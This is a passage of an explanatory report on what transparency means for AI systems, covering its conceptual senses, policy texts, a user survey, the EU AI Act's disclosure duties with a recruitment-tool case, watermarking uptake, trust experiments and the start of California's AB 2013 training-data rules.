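# What transparency means for AI systems, and how practice falls short of the ideal

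## What transparency means when it is said of AI

In artificial intelligence (AI), transparency means that people can find out something about an AI system or the organisations that build and use it. The term covers a notice that a chatbot is a machine, a summary of the material a model learned from, the release of the numbers inside the model, a letter explaining why a loan was refused, an audit of a hiring tool, and a company's account of its own product's dangers.

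*Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cites a count of 84 AI ethics guidelines in which transparency was the most common principle. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI made transparency one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Under that heading, the group asked for traceable data, explanations suited to the person concerned, and notice to people that they are dealing with a machine. It never defined the word, and *Varieties of Transparency*, by Andrada, Clowes and Smart, starts from that omission.

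Three terms help to keep the uses apart. The *object* of transparency is what the information is about, such as training data, a model, a decision, a process or a company's conduct. The *recipient* is the person or body that should get the information. A *disclosure* is the act of giving the information, or the document that contains it, and the recipient may learn nothing from it.

### Seeing into and seeing through

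In everyday speech, "transparent" can mean open to inspection, like a parliamentary committee when outsiders can inspect how it reaches its decisions, or unnoticed, like a clean window. Andrada and colleagues find both senses in talk about technology. They call the first *reflective transparency*, or "seeing into", and they call a tool *transparent-in-use* when its user sees through it to the task. Computer scientists often use the word in the second sense, calling a program transparent to the user if it runs out of sight.

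A system can be transparent in either sense without being transparent in the other. A broken device can be understandable to its owner but useless for its purpose. Facebook users move easily among their friends' news, while the mechanism that ranks and selects it stays hidden. Increasing one kind of transparency can also reduce the other. A navigation app that explained every change of route to someone driving at speed would be dangerous, though the same driver, planning a journey at home, may well want to know why the app prefers one road.

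Demands for transparency in AI policy are about being able to inspect systems. Smooth design tends to work against this, since people have little reason to examine a tool that never interrupts them. Ethicists have focused mostly on inspecting information about algorithms and training data. Andrada and colleagues add the material side of a system (its energy use, hardware and the labour behind it) and its effects on the user, such as a driver's declining ability to navigate without the app. They also treat transparency as a relation between a system and a person or group. The same code may be open to an engineer but closed to the people whose applications it is used to decide, so a claim that a system is transparent has to specify to whom.

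### An ideal from government and business

The demand for inspection is much older than AI. *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) traces it to the Enlightenment idea that citizens can and should scrutinise their government. A Swedish law of 1766 gave the public access to state documents and the right to print what was in them. Sweden was long an exception among secretive bureaucracies, but openness spread among governments after the middle of the twentieth century, and faster after the Cold War, with global markets and the internet. In business, the demand for transparency draws on economists' concern about information asymmetry, where one party to a deal knows more than the other. The financial crises of the 1990s and the corporate scandals of the early 2000s made disclosure to investors a political cause. Programmers added a third tradition from the 1980s, when the free software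 movement argued for sharing source code.

These traditions variously sought to control rulers, promote fair dealing in markets, and speed up innovation. All of these aims survive in arguments about AI, where they sometimes conflict. Aula and Erkkilä observe that civil society groups can appeal to the democratic ideal to demand regulation, while companies can appeal to the economic one to resist it.

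The word "transparency" also relies on a metaphor that treats knowing as seeing. People say that they "see" a point or that an argument is "clear", and they call a machine they do not understand a "black box". Larsson and Heintz argue that this metaphor gives transparency automatic approval, whatever a particular disclosure achieves. They also chart the word's use in academic publications, which rose from close to zero before 1970 to almost 7,000 in 2018. That rise is weak evidence of growing interest in transparency as openness, because physics, materials science and optics come first in their breakdown by field, and there the word mostly concerns light passing through a material.

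### Explanation, interpretability and accountability

Related terms are often used in place of transparency. *Interpretability* is the degree to which people can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. An *explanation* is an account given to a particular recipient of why a system produced a result. Transparency is broader than both. Larsson and Heintz mention a report on "algorithmic transparency" that lists six matters to address besides the algorithm itself: data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage.

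Interpretability and explanation also differ more than they seem to. Computer scientists in the field of explainable AI build methods that show, for instance, how strongly each input pushed a model towards its output. Ordinary people expect something else from an explanation, according to research by Tim Miller summarised in *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023). They ask why one thing happened instead of another, settle on one or two causes out of many, care more about causes than about probabilities, and expect to be able to ask further questions. A bar chart of forty statistical weights meets few of these expectations. Even data scientists, in a study by Kaur and colleagues (2020), trusted visual explanations too much and failed to notice when models misbehaved.

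*Accountability* means that someone has to answer for what a system does and may face consequences. Aula and Erkkilä report that writers disagree on how transparency relates to it. Some hold that transparency is itself a form of accountability, some that it is only a first step, and others that everything depends on which part of a system becomes visible. The trade in personal data counts against the first position. Many of its practices are politically suspect but legal, so full disclosure would reveal conduct that nobody has the power to punish. Transparency can also serve trust, but this purpose can conflict with accountability, because an organisation that discloses to win acceptance for AI will choose different facts from one that discloses so that others can control the technology.

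### Opacity and the limits of looking

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning, the technique by which a program derives its rules from examples. The first is secrecy, when a company or state hides how its system works. The second is lack of expertise, because reading code is a specialist skill even when the code is available. The third is inherent to machine learning, because a trained model combines many numbers by mathematical optimisation, and nothing guarantees that the result corresponds to steps a person could follow. *Data over dialogue* (2025), an article on AI in medicine, calls this third source "cognitive mismatch".

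Each source of opacity needs its own remedy. A legal duty to publish can end secrecy, but it doesn't address lack of expertise or the mismatch. According to *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), systems that explain their own results could help with both of these, whereas secrecy is hard to overcome and sometimes worth keeping. This seems too hopeful about explanations, since Kaur's data scientists had the expertise and the tools and still misjudged their models. Education is the obvious remedy for lack of expertise, but Larsson and colleagues warn that a policy built on "AI literacy" can shift the work of scrutiny from companies and authorities to individual users.

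In *Seeing without knowing*, first published in 2016, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticized the metaphor of transparency itself. They listed ten limits of transparency, several of which bear directly on AI. The central one is that seeing a thing is different from understanding it. *Rideshare Transparency* (2024), a study of what gig drivers want from the platforms they work for, restates their point that revealing a system's parts and data is not enough to understand or govern it. A further difficulty is that developers retrain and update systems, so an inspection describes only the version that existed at the time.

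Transparency can also be disconnected from power, in that a person who learns of a wrong may be unable to do anything about it. Sebastião and Dias (2025), in *AI Transparency*, list this among the limits that Ananny and Crawford identified. According to the summary in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), visibility can also do harm by weakening the people under observation, strengthening untrustworthy actors and creating false confidence in systems too complex to understand. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) extends the concern to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Disclosure about them can shift the burden of judgement onto users who lack the training for it, and a company can use disclosure to hide things.

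Ananny and Crawford's alternative is to look across a system as well as inside it, at how its people, institutions and machines connect. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* concludes from all this that the ideal rests on fundamentally flawed assumptions. It is safer to conclude only that transparency is not enough on its own. Access to a system's inner parts does not guarantee understanding, and some useful knowledge does not require it. Auditors, for example, can test a system from outside by comparing its results for different groups. But as Andrada and colleagues argue, a person who can see nothing of how a system works has little prospect of controlling it, so these limits do not justify doing without transparency.

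### One benefits system, three objects

An invented example shows how much depends on what is being made transparent. Suppose a city welfare office buys software that gives every application for housing benefit a risk score from 0 to 100. The supplier trained the model on ten years of the office's closed files. Applications that score above 70 go to an investigator and wait for weeks, while the rest go straight to payment. A cleaner with irregular shifts applies and scores 78, so the application goes to an investigator.

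Transparency about the *data* could mean a description of the old files: the years they cover, the facts they contain about each household, and how a file came to be marked "fraud found". A statistician might notice from it that investigators used to visit mainly two districts, so the files show fraud where they looked for it. The cleaner would learn nothing from it about her own delay. She needs the facts about herself that the software used, which would show whether it mistook one good month for her regular income. Aula and Erkkilä make this distinction between training data and the operational data behind a single decision, and note that privacy restricts who may see the operational data. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) rank levels of disclosure about training data, from written descriptions up to full access.

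A *model* could be called transparent if anyone can download its weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its behaviour. If the model is a neural network with millions of weights, publishing them ends the secrecy but does not reduce the mismatch with human reasoning. If it is a table of points with twelve lines, the cleaner's adviser can work out the score by hand. Outsiders can inspect both models, but only the table is interpretable to the adviser. (The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency for the computing system alone.) If the table is published, applicants could shape their answers to fit it, and Larsson and Heintz give such gaming as a reason to limit openness. Neither model would explain why the threshold is 70, because the office chose that number separately, perhaps because it employs eleven investigators.

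That choice belongs to the *process*. Transparency about the process would cover who bought the software and on what terms, who set the threshold, whether investigators see the score before they open the file, how many flagged applications turn out to be in order, and how a claimant can object. With these facts, a councillor could challenge the policy and the cleaner could appeal, even if nobody in the office could explain how the model arrived at 78. An office could also publish its data and model in full without disclosing any of these facts. Public bodies often depend on private technology whose makers treat the operating details as business secrets, and Aula and Erkkilä point out that this makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a mistake.

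### Four policy documents compared

Official texts slide between these objects. Sebastião and Dias compared four of them: China's Next Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, the 2019 Recommendation on AI of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024. They searched each text by software for "transparency", "accountability", "responsibility" and related forms, kept the sentences before and after each hit, and sorted the passages into five frames, that is, ways of presenting the subject:

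- understandability and explainability
- accountability and governance
- user awareness and communication
- documentation and access to information
- ethical and legal compliance

They also coded two contrasts from Ananny and Crawford. *Event* transparency means disclosing particular data points, results or effects of a system, while *process* transparency means showing the logic, steps and rules that determine how it works. Under *soft* accountability, an organisation must answer for its actions but complies voluntarily. Under *hard* accountability, someone can punish it or make it pay compensation.

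| Document | Event or process | Soft or hard accountability | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's plan (2017) | No code: "does not explicitly mention transparency as a focus area" | No clear responsibilities | Central government, by implication |
| OECD Recommendation (2019) | Both | Soft | "AI actors", with no particular body named |
| White House Blueprint (2022) | Event | Soft | Designers, developers and deployers |
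| EU AI Act (2024) | Event | Soft and hard | Providers and deployers, with national authorities enforcing |

The AI Act contains all five frames, and the OECD text contains three. Sebastião and Dias conclude that the documents favour events over how systems work, and soft accountability over hard accountability.

The coding is too coarse to support the first of those conclusions. The Blueprint is coded as "event", but the passage quoted in support asks for clear descriptions of "the overall system functioning", which is process by the article's own definition. If it were coded as both, the AI Act would be the only document coded as "event" alone. The Act contains several duties with different recipients, which a single code cannot represent. Its "soft" and "hard" labels both rest on Article 50, and the sentence chosen to illustrate softness begins "Providers shall ensure", which is binding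 language. The article describes China's plan as emphasising transparency in one part of the results and as failing to mention it in another. It also lists the OECD Recommendation as binding in its account of the method and as non-binding in its conclusion.

A more serious problem than these slips is that Sebastião and Dias dropped the contrast most useful for judging whether transparency works in practice. They had planned to code whether each text called for "clear" information, meaning reliable information about how an institution performs, or "fuzzy" information, which is nominal or unreliable. They decided that the contrast was too subjective and that the two kinds were too hard to tell apart in the documents. Their finding on responsibility is sounder. Of the four texts, only the AI Act places transparency duties on identified parties and backs them with penalties.

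### What users, builders and policymakers want

Policy texts record what governments mean by transparency, while *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who might use it. The survey ran from October 2025 to April 2026 and covered generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Its 400 respondents were 250 ordinary users, 94 people who build AI systems or products, and 56 who make or advise on policy. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the importance of 13 features, including source citations, confidence indicators, information on training data and independent audits. They then said whether the AI tool they had last used, or used regularly, offered each feature. Twenty users were selected for follow-up group sessions. In the first session, they discussed the same questions.

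Users, policymakers and builders all cared most about accuracy and privacy when using AI, and average importance was between 82 and 84 out of 100 in each group. But users reported only 47% of the features as available, compared with 60% for policymakers and 65% for builders. Smith and colleagues subtract availability from importance to get a gap of about 35 points for users, 22 or 23 for policymakers and 17 to 19 for builders (their text and a chart note give slightly different figures). Only 28% of users said that current practice met their needs very well, against 53% of builders. The form that disclosure takes may be part of the reason. System cards, the documents in which developers describe a released system, its tests and its limits, were familiar to 73% of builders but only 29% of users.

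What users wanted also changed with the task. In an everyday scenario, 12% of users chose a statement of the tool's limits as one of the three most useful features, compared with 44% of the same people when the question was about health. Labels that identify AI output, the subject of much recent legislation, were a low priority for most respondents. About a third of policymakers put knowing that something came from an AI among the two things that mattered most to them, compared with no more than 15% of users or builders.

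The gap scores subtract a percentage of yes answers from an average rating. These are different kinds of quantity, so 35 points has no meaning in itself, though the ranking of the groups is clear. The calculation leaves out people who did not know whether a feature existed, who were 121 of the 400 for independent audits. The survey measures perception, and the groups may have been thinking of different tools. The researchers recruited most of the policymakers through their own contacts. The agreement about goals is weaker evidence than the difference in availability, because respondents picked goals from a short list that the researchers supplied. Even so, the study makes it harder to blame everything on confusion about the concept, because people who want much the same things report very different access.

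### Narrowing the word

*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) describes transparency as a "suitcase word", one into which people pack many meanings, and tabulates seven definitions. For a policymaker, it is meaningful information about consumer data in comprehensible language. For a scientist, it may be whatever another laboratory needs to reproduce a result, and for a fairness researcher, information on how a system represents and treats different groups. Some vagueness may be useful, since the paper accepts that a broad term can unite research communities behind common high-level aims. A privacy campaigner, an engineer and a financial regulator can all sign a declaration in favour of transparency, even if they would probably not all support a demand that developers publish model weights.

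Mei and colleagues rightly answer that concrete aims need more precise language. It is easy to agree on a broad word until somebody has to act on it. The European Union's data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information", and legal scholars and engineers have had to guess what that requires. Likewise, a developer's claim that a model is transparent can't be tested until it is clear what is transparent and to whom. Smith and colleagues would even rename laws that only require AI labels "disclosure laws", because calling them transparency laws suggests that the larger problem has been dealt with. Mei and colleagues' own ideal is information that is honest, understandable to its recipient and relevant to what users observe. This ideal suits the cleaner better than the auditor, who may need a technical file that no user could read.

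Principles can therefore keep the broad word, while duties and technical claims need answers to four questions, which apply to every case that follows.

1. **What does someone disclose?** The benefits office could answer with its data, its model or its process, and each answer would leave the others dark.
2. **To whom?** Kemper and Kolkman, in *Transparent to whom?* (2019), argue that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, people able and willing to examine what comes out.
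3. **For what purpose?** In *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) the test is whether people in a given role, such as job candidates, recruiters or auditors, can get answers to the questions their role entitles them to ask. Disclosure with no such purpose becomes a token.
4. **Who checks?** An unverified disclosure is only as good as the discloser's word.

Shen and colleagues distinguish three gaps that can open when the answers do not fit together. The *specification gap* is between the stated aim of a disclosure rule and what the rule requires people to disclose. The *enforcement gap* is between what a rule requires and what anyone delivers and checks. Their example is the American nutrition label, often held up as a model for AI. Random samples in 1994 showed that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the agencies responsible later gave up random sampling. The *impact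 gap*, which their introduction also calls the outcome gap, is between the publication of information and any change in what people understand or do. Shen and colleagues framed all three gaps for training data, but the definitions also fit models, decisions, processes and companies, and this report applies them to those as well.

The welfare office could have any of these problems. Suppose a city rule is meant to let claimants contest their scores. If it requires only a general description of the software, the cleaner cannot use that to contest her score, even if the office complies fully, and the rule must be rewritten. If the rule entitles her to the facts behind her score and the office sends only half of them, or wrong ones, she needs an inspector with the power to look at the files. If the office sends all the facts, correctly, in nineteen pages that she never uses, a stricter inspector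 will not help her.

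## One law, several duties: transparency in the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The law sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and gives duties mainly to the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses the system in its own work. Its preamble takes up the seven requirements that the Commission's expert group set out in 2019 and describes what transparency involves. According to Recital 27, which the commentary *Transparency Obligations* quotes, AI systems should allow "appropriate traceability and explainability". People should also know when they are dealing with an AI system, deployers should know what it can and cannot do, and affected persons should know their rights.

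That sentence covers several objects of transparency and at least three recipients. Under it, affected people would learn about their rights, but not necessarily about the system or the decision. It is also part of a recital, which explains the law but doesn't bind anyone. The binding duties are in separate articles, which differ in what someone must disclose, to whom and why.

| Article | Who informs | Object | Recipient | Purpose |
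|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | The system's purpose, accuracy, limits and oversight | Deployer | To interpret the output and use it properly |
| 50(1) | Provider | The fact that the other party is a machine | Person interacting with it | To avoid over-reliance and adjust trust |
| 50(2) | Provider | The artificial origin of content, in a form software can read | Anyone exposed to the content, and bodies such as platforms, researchers and authorities | To tell AI content from other content |
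| 50(3) | Deployer | The use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | People exposed to it | To protect privacy |
| 50(4) | Deployer | The artificial origin of deepfakes and some published texts | The audience | To prevent deception |
| 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documents about the model and its training data | Authorities, businesses building on the model, the public | To allow supervision and informed use |
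| 86 | Deployer | The AI system's role in one decision, and the decision's main elements | Affected person | To let the person exercise their rights |

### From the technical manual to the single decision

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 13 applies to high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants. The provider must supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could make it harmful or less accurate, and the measures for human oversight. The provider must include figures on performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and details of the system's capacity to help explain its output only "where applicable". According to Recital 72, the duty exists because some systems are opaque and complex and deployers need help to meet their own obligations. Article 13 does not require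 anyone to pass the instructions on to the people the system assesses.

Article 50 does require disclosure to the public, but of much less information. Providers of chatbots and similar systems must design them so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a line in the terms and conditions is insufficient, as is a vague reference to an "assistant" or a general statement that a website's services use AI. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but providers will probably have to add reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions, health advice or systems that children use.

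Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text, sound, images or video to mark the output so that software can detect its origin. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, meaning artificial images, audio or video that resemble real people, things or events and could pass as authentic. They must also label AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. People exposed to emotion recognition are entitled to know that such a system is operating. This rule does not entitle them to know what the system is for, according to the European Commission's Q&A *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

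Article 53 covers *general-purpose AI models*, the Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks and that other companies build into products. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, lists the documents a model's provider must prepare: technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of training data. The summary is the only one the provider must publish.

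Article 86, in the European Commission's text, is the only one of the four articles that gives individuals a right to an explanation of a particular decision. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from most kinds of high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not apply where other EU law already provides it, as data protection law partly does.

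### A job applicant meets each duty

*Transparency as Answerability*, published in October 2026, draws on the assessment of a commercial recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The supplier accepts that the tool is high-risk under the Act. The tool first removes candidates who lack a mandatory qualification, then interviews the rest by chat, scores their answers and ranks them for the recruiter. The supplier and the municipality jointly write a template that sets the questions and the weight of each score. Simple rules score some answers and language models score others. For a minority of candidates, outsourced human evaluators score the answers on competence instead. The paper reports that the output did not show which candidates these were.

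Suppose an applicant completes the chat and is rejected. Article 50(1) requires the supplier to make sure she knew she was chatting with a machine. A banner above the chat window would satisfy this, but she would not learn from it what the criteria were or how her answers counted. If she was one of the candidates scored by people, the banner may even lead her to think a machine judged her, although it was accurate about the chat.

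Article 13 obliges the supplier to give the municipality a manual but gives the applicant no right to see it. If the supplier built the tool on another company's general-purpose model, Article 53 entitles the supplier to documentation about that model. The applicant can read the public summary of the model's training data, but that doesn't explain why she scored, say, 61 and another candidate 74. Only Article 86 concerns her own case, and it applies only if she asks after the decision.

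The applicant would not get even the first notice if the tool ranked written applications in the background and never spoke to anyone. The European Commission's guidelines place such decision-support systems outside Article 50(1), because the duty depends on direct interaction. Article 50(1) therefore covers a chatbot that tells an applicant the office's opening hours but not software that ranks her application. A footnote in the guidelines says that Article 26(11) fills this gap by requiring deployers of high-risk systems that make or assist decisions to inform the people subject to them, but that rule does not apply yet.

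In Shen and colleagues' terms, this is a specification gap when measured against Recital 27, since every party could comply fully and still leave the applicant unable to trace or explain anything. The gap is smaller when measured against the stated purpose of each article. Article 13 is meant to help deployers and Article 50(1) to prevent people from mistaking machines for humans, so neither can be faulted for leaving a rejection unexplained. It would be a mistake to call the tool "transparent under the AI Act" just because its supplier has met one of these duties.

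### Which questions the tool could answer

*Transparency as Answerability* models the decision process as a network to check whether people in each role can get the answers they are entitled to. Its points, called sites, hold information, such as a CV, an applicant's answers or a score. Its links, called channels, are operations, such as scoring or a selection meeting, that turn one piece of information into another. Each question corresponds to a set of alternative networks, one for each possible answer, and the process settles the question if its structure fits exactly one of them. For example, the structure shows that the tool does not use the CV in scoring, because no channel leads from the CV to the score. It does not settle whether the scoring is automatic, because three automatic channels and one human channel lead to the score. Answering that question for a given applicant requires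 a record of the path her answers took.

Each role also has two kinds of access: knowledge of how the process is built, as in a manual, and sight of the actual values in a particular case, as on a gauge. A system is transparent to people in a role only if this access answers every question they legitimately have in that role. *Transparency as Answerability* adds a cautious rule: if a score could have come about by a route that someone cannot see, that person may not treat the visible steps as the explanation.

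The model is useful because it separates failures that the phrase "not transparent" lumps together. If an answer doesn't exist anywhere, for example because nobody took minutes at a meeting, the remedy is to keep a record. If the answer exists but never reaches the person who needs it, the remedy is to pass it on. The model leaves out whether that person would understand the answer, on the ground that a clear explanation is worthless if it is untrue. It also depends on someone choosing the right questions, which is a legal and moral matter that the model can't settle.

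The assessment rested on more than ten hours of interviews with recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the supplier, and on documents from both organisations. The municipality had not yet installed the tool, so the comparison was between its existing process and three possible ways of adding the software:

- The tool takes in applications and checks mandatory requirements, and people assess everyone who passes.
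- The tool's scores replace the separate scores that the recruiter and the hiring manager used to give before their selection meeting.
- The meeting disappears, and only candidates above a cut-off in the tool's ranking go on to tests and interviews with people.

In the first arrangement, every question stayed as answerable as before. The table gives some of the judgements for the other two. "Indirectly" means the person depends on someone in another role for the answer.

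| Question | Who asks | Before the tool | Tool replaces the first human scores | Tool alone excludes low-ranked candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did the criteria affect my outcome? | Applicant | Yes, indirectly | Partly, indirectly | Partly, indirectly |
| Does this candidate meet the criteria? | Recruiter | Yes | Partly | No, for those excluded |
| Which steps use personal data, and can we trace it? | Personnel manager | Yes | No | No |
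| What was the decision based on? | Person hearing an appeal | Yes, indirectly | Partly | Partly |
| Did the office follow its procedure? | Person hearing an appeal | No | Partly | Partly |

The last row shows an improvement. The municipality's selection process was not open before it used AI. It was informal, and nobody formally recorded why the selection meeting chose one candidate over another. Software that stores every answer and score leaves better evidence than a conversation does.

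The undisclosed human scoring and the unrecorded meetings accounted for many of the poor ratings. After the assessment, the supplier had to disclose which candidates humans had scored, and the municipality introduced new routines for recording informal decisions. Both changes are easier than making a language model interpretable, and each gave people in several roles better answers.

The case also shows why complying with Article 13 would not guarantee a good explanation under Article 86. The supplier's manual described when the tool sends answers to human evaluators, but a deployer could not tell from it whether a particular applicant's score had come from a person. The municipality might then have explained in good faith how the AI system scored her, when a person had done it. The two methods also differed, since the human evaluators took earlier answers into account and the software scored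 each answer separately. The supplier could even provide the same manual for all three arrangements, though in one of them people assess every qualified applicant and in another no person ever looks at those below the cut-off.

The evidence comes from one municipality and one cooperative supplier. *Transparency as Answerability* lists no applicants among the people interviewed, so the applicant's questions are what others thought an applicant would ask. The paper discloses that its first author, Mattias Brännström, co-owns the auditing firm that was paid for the assessment. A careful flow chart would probably have revealed both faults without the mathematics. The formal model adds a consistent way to judge more than twenty questions across several designs before anyone buys the software.

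It also offers a reading of "meaningful" in Article 86, under which an explanation is meaningful to people in a role if it settles the questions they legitimately need answered. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations, similarly argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation has to enable people to challenge the decision effectively. A letter stating that software "supported" the selection would fall short on either reading. However, the article also allows a weaker reading, because "main elements" could mean little more than a list of criteria.

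### What applies now

The EU has delayed the duties that would help the applicant most. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers Article 13 and the notice to affected people in Article 26(11). The lawmakers justified it by saying that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance.

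The Act will apply to high-risk systems put on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private employer that buys a recruitment tool in 2027 and doesn't change its design significantly may therefore never come under these rules, while a municipality using the same tool would have until 2030 to comply.

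It is less clear whether the postponement affects Article 86, the right to an explanation. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its start date has not formally changed. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today would probably be told that no recruitment tool yet legally counts as high-risk. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, it is safer not to rely on the right before December 2027.

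Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Only the marking duty had a grace period. Providers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to make the output detectable. Content generated before 2 August needs no label. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026, and Wilson Sonsini notes that models already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply.

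National authorities handle most enforcement of Article 50. The AI Office is responsible for systems whose provider also provides the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission warned that effective enforcement would depend on member states properly designating and funding their authorities.

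Companies can show that they meet the marking and labelling duties by signing a voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content, which the European Commission has assessed as adequate. The first list of signatories included more than 180 organisations. Companies that do not sign may use other methods, though the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information. The code does not cover the chatbot or emotion recognition notices.

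### Marking before it was compulsory

*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice and Implications under the new EU AI Act* (2025), by Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig, examined 50 widely used image generators, ranging from those of companies with their own models to apps built on someone else's. It looked for labels that a viewer can see and for marks that software can read, such as information stored with the file or a *watermark*, a signal hidden in the image itself. It found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of the systems and visible labelling in 18%.

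These figures describe voluntary practice more than a year before the duty took effect, so they do not show that anyone broke the law. They also count systems rather than images, so if the most popular generators mark their output and small apps do not, the share of marked images could be well above 38%. The 18% is an even poorer measure of compliance, because the duty to visibly label deepfakes falls on whoever deploys the generator, and many generated images are not deepfakes. The study does show that most providers had not adopted marking voluntarily, although the technique existed and the law had already been passed.

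The number of signatories to the code is more recent than the 38% figure, but the two cannot be compared to measure progress, because signing is a commitment and signatories can include deployers as well as makers of generators. Measuring progress would require repeating the count now that the transition has ended, and testing whether the marks survive when people crop, compress or repost an image.

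The stated purpose of marking is to let people distinguish AI content from other content. A mark is informative wherever it appears, but viewers can infer little from its absence until nearly every generator uses one. Suppose half of the pictures someone sees are artificial, and 40% of the artificial ones carry a readable mark. Three in eight of the unmarked pictures would then be artificial. If 95% of the artificial pictures were marked, the figure would fall to about one in twenty.

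The law does not cover every step from generator to viewer. According to the European Commission's guidelines, people who make deepfakes in a purely personal capacity and post them on social media have no duty to label them. Platforms that only carry other people's content are not deployers, so Article 50 does not require them to preserve marks, though the Commission strongly encourages them to. The generator's provider must still mark the file, but a platform can remove the mark before viewers see it without anyone breaching Article 50.

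Responsibility is also spread widely among the companies that offer AI apps. A small company that puts its own name on an image app is a provider, even if another firm trained the model. The Commission would like model developers to build in marking so that every app inherits it, but Article 50 covers systems and does not bind developers who supply only a model. Most apps do not mark their images, and marking inside the model would probably reach them sooner than inspecting each one.

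### Disclosure and trust

The European Commission describes the Article 50 duties as intended to foster trust and integrity in the information ecosystem. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports thirteen experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust. Participants consistently placed less trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI for a task than in those that used it without disclosing it. The experiments covered professors, analysts, designers and investment funds, among others. Students' trust in a professor, for example, was about 16% lower when the professor admitted to grading with AI.

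Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, because people regard using AI as a departure from the proper way to do the work. Rewording the disclosure did not remove the loss, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was only reduced among participants who liked technology or thought it accurate. People whose AI use was exposed by a third party lost more trust than those who disclosed it themselves.

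This is strong evidence against the simple claim that people trust others more for being open about using AI. It bears less directly on Article 50, because most of the tasks in the experiments, such as grading, fall outside the labelling duty, which covers deepfakes and certain published texts. A chatbot notice also differs from the disclosures in the experiments, since it identifies the other party as a machine rather than revealing that a person used AI. Participants also reacted to short scenarios, and their reactions may weaken as AI use becomes ordinary.

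A defender of disclosure can reply that it aims for warranted trust, meaning trust in proportion to how much something deserves it, rather than simply more trust. The Act supports this reply. The European Commission's guidelines cite a recital to explain that the chatbot notice is meant to avoid over-reliance and allow people to calibrate their trust. If a label corrects readers who had assumed that a person checked every line of an article, their trust ought to fall, and that fall would be a sign that the label had worked.

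The reply is right about the aim, but the lower trust found in the experiments is better calibrated only if trust was too high before. A professor who uses AI carefully and one who never checks the grades it gives would make the same disclosure. Students who lowered their trust in both by the same amount would be too harsh on the careful professor and perhaps too lenient on the careless one, because a bare label gives them no way to tell the two apart. To test for warranted trust, an experiment would have to vary the quality of the AI-assisted work and measure whether disclosure helped people distinguish good from bad. Information about error rates or human checking might help them do so, but Article 50 does not require it.

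The trust penalty also creates a problem for compliance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm loses 10 points of trust if it discloses its AI use and 15 if someone else exposes it. A firm that cared only about its reputation would do better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure was above two in three. This is an argument for compulsory disclosure backed by fines, since firms that hide their AI use would otherwise gain an advantage over those that admit it. Detection also matters, because fines do little to deter firms that don't expect to be caught.

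Publishers don't have to label AI text on public matters if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission requires the review to examine the substance of the text, so a spelling check alone doesn't qualify. Readers can't see which kind of check took place, and a publisher that expects a label to reduce trust has a reason to describe a quick look as a review. To check whether a review was adequate, an authority will have to ask for evidence of who examined the text and what they had the power to change.

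## Training data in California: the AB 2013 disclosures

The EU AI Act spreads its transparency duties over several objects. AB 2013, a California law of September 2024, deals with training data alone. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to describe on their websites the material from which their systems learned. The duty covers systems that became available to Californians at any time since the start of 2022, free or paid, and it applies again whenever a developer substantially modifies one. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code requires "a high-level summary of the datasets" on twelve topics:

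1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range
4. the types of data points
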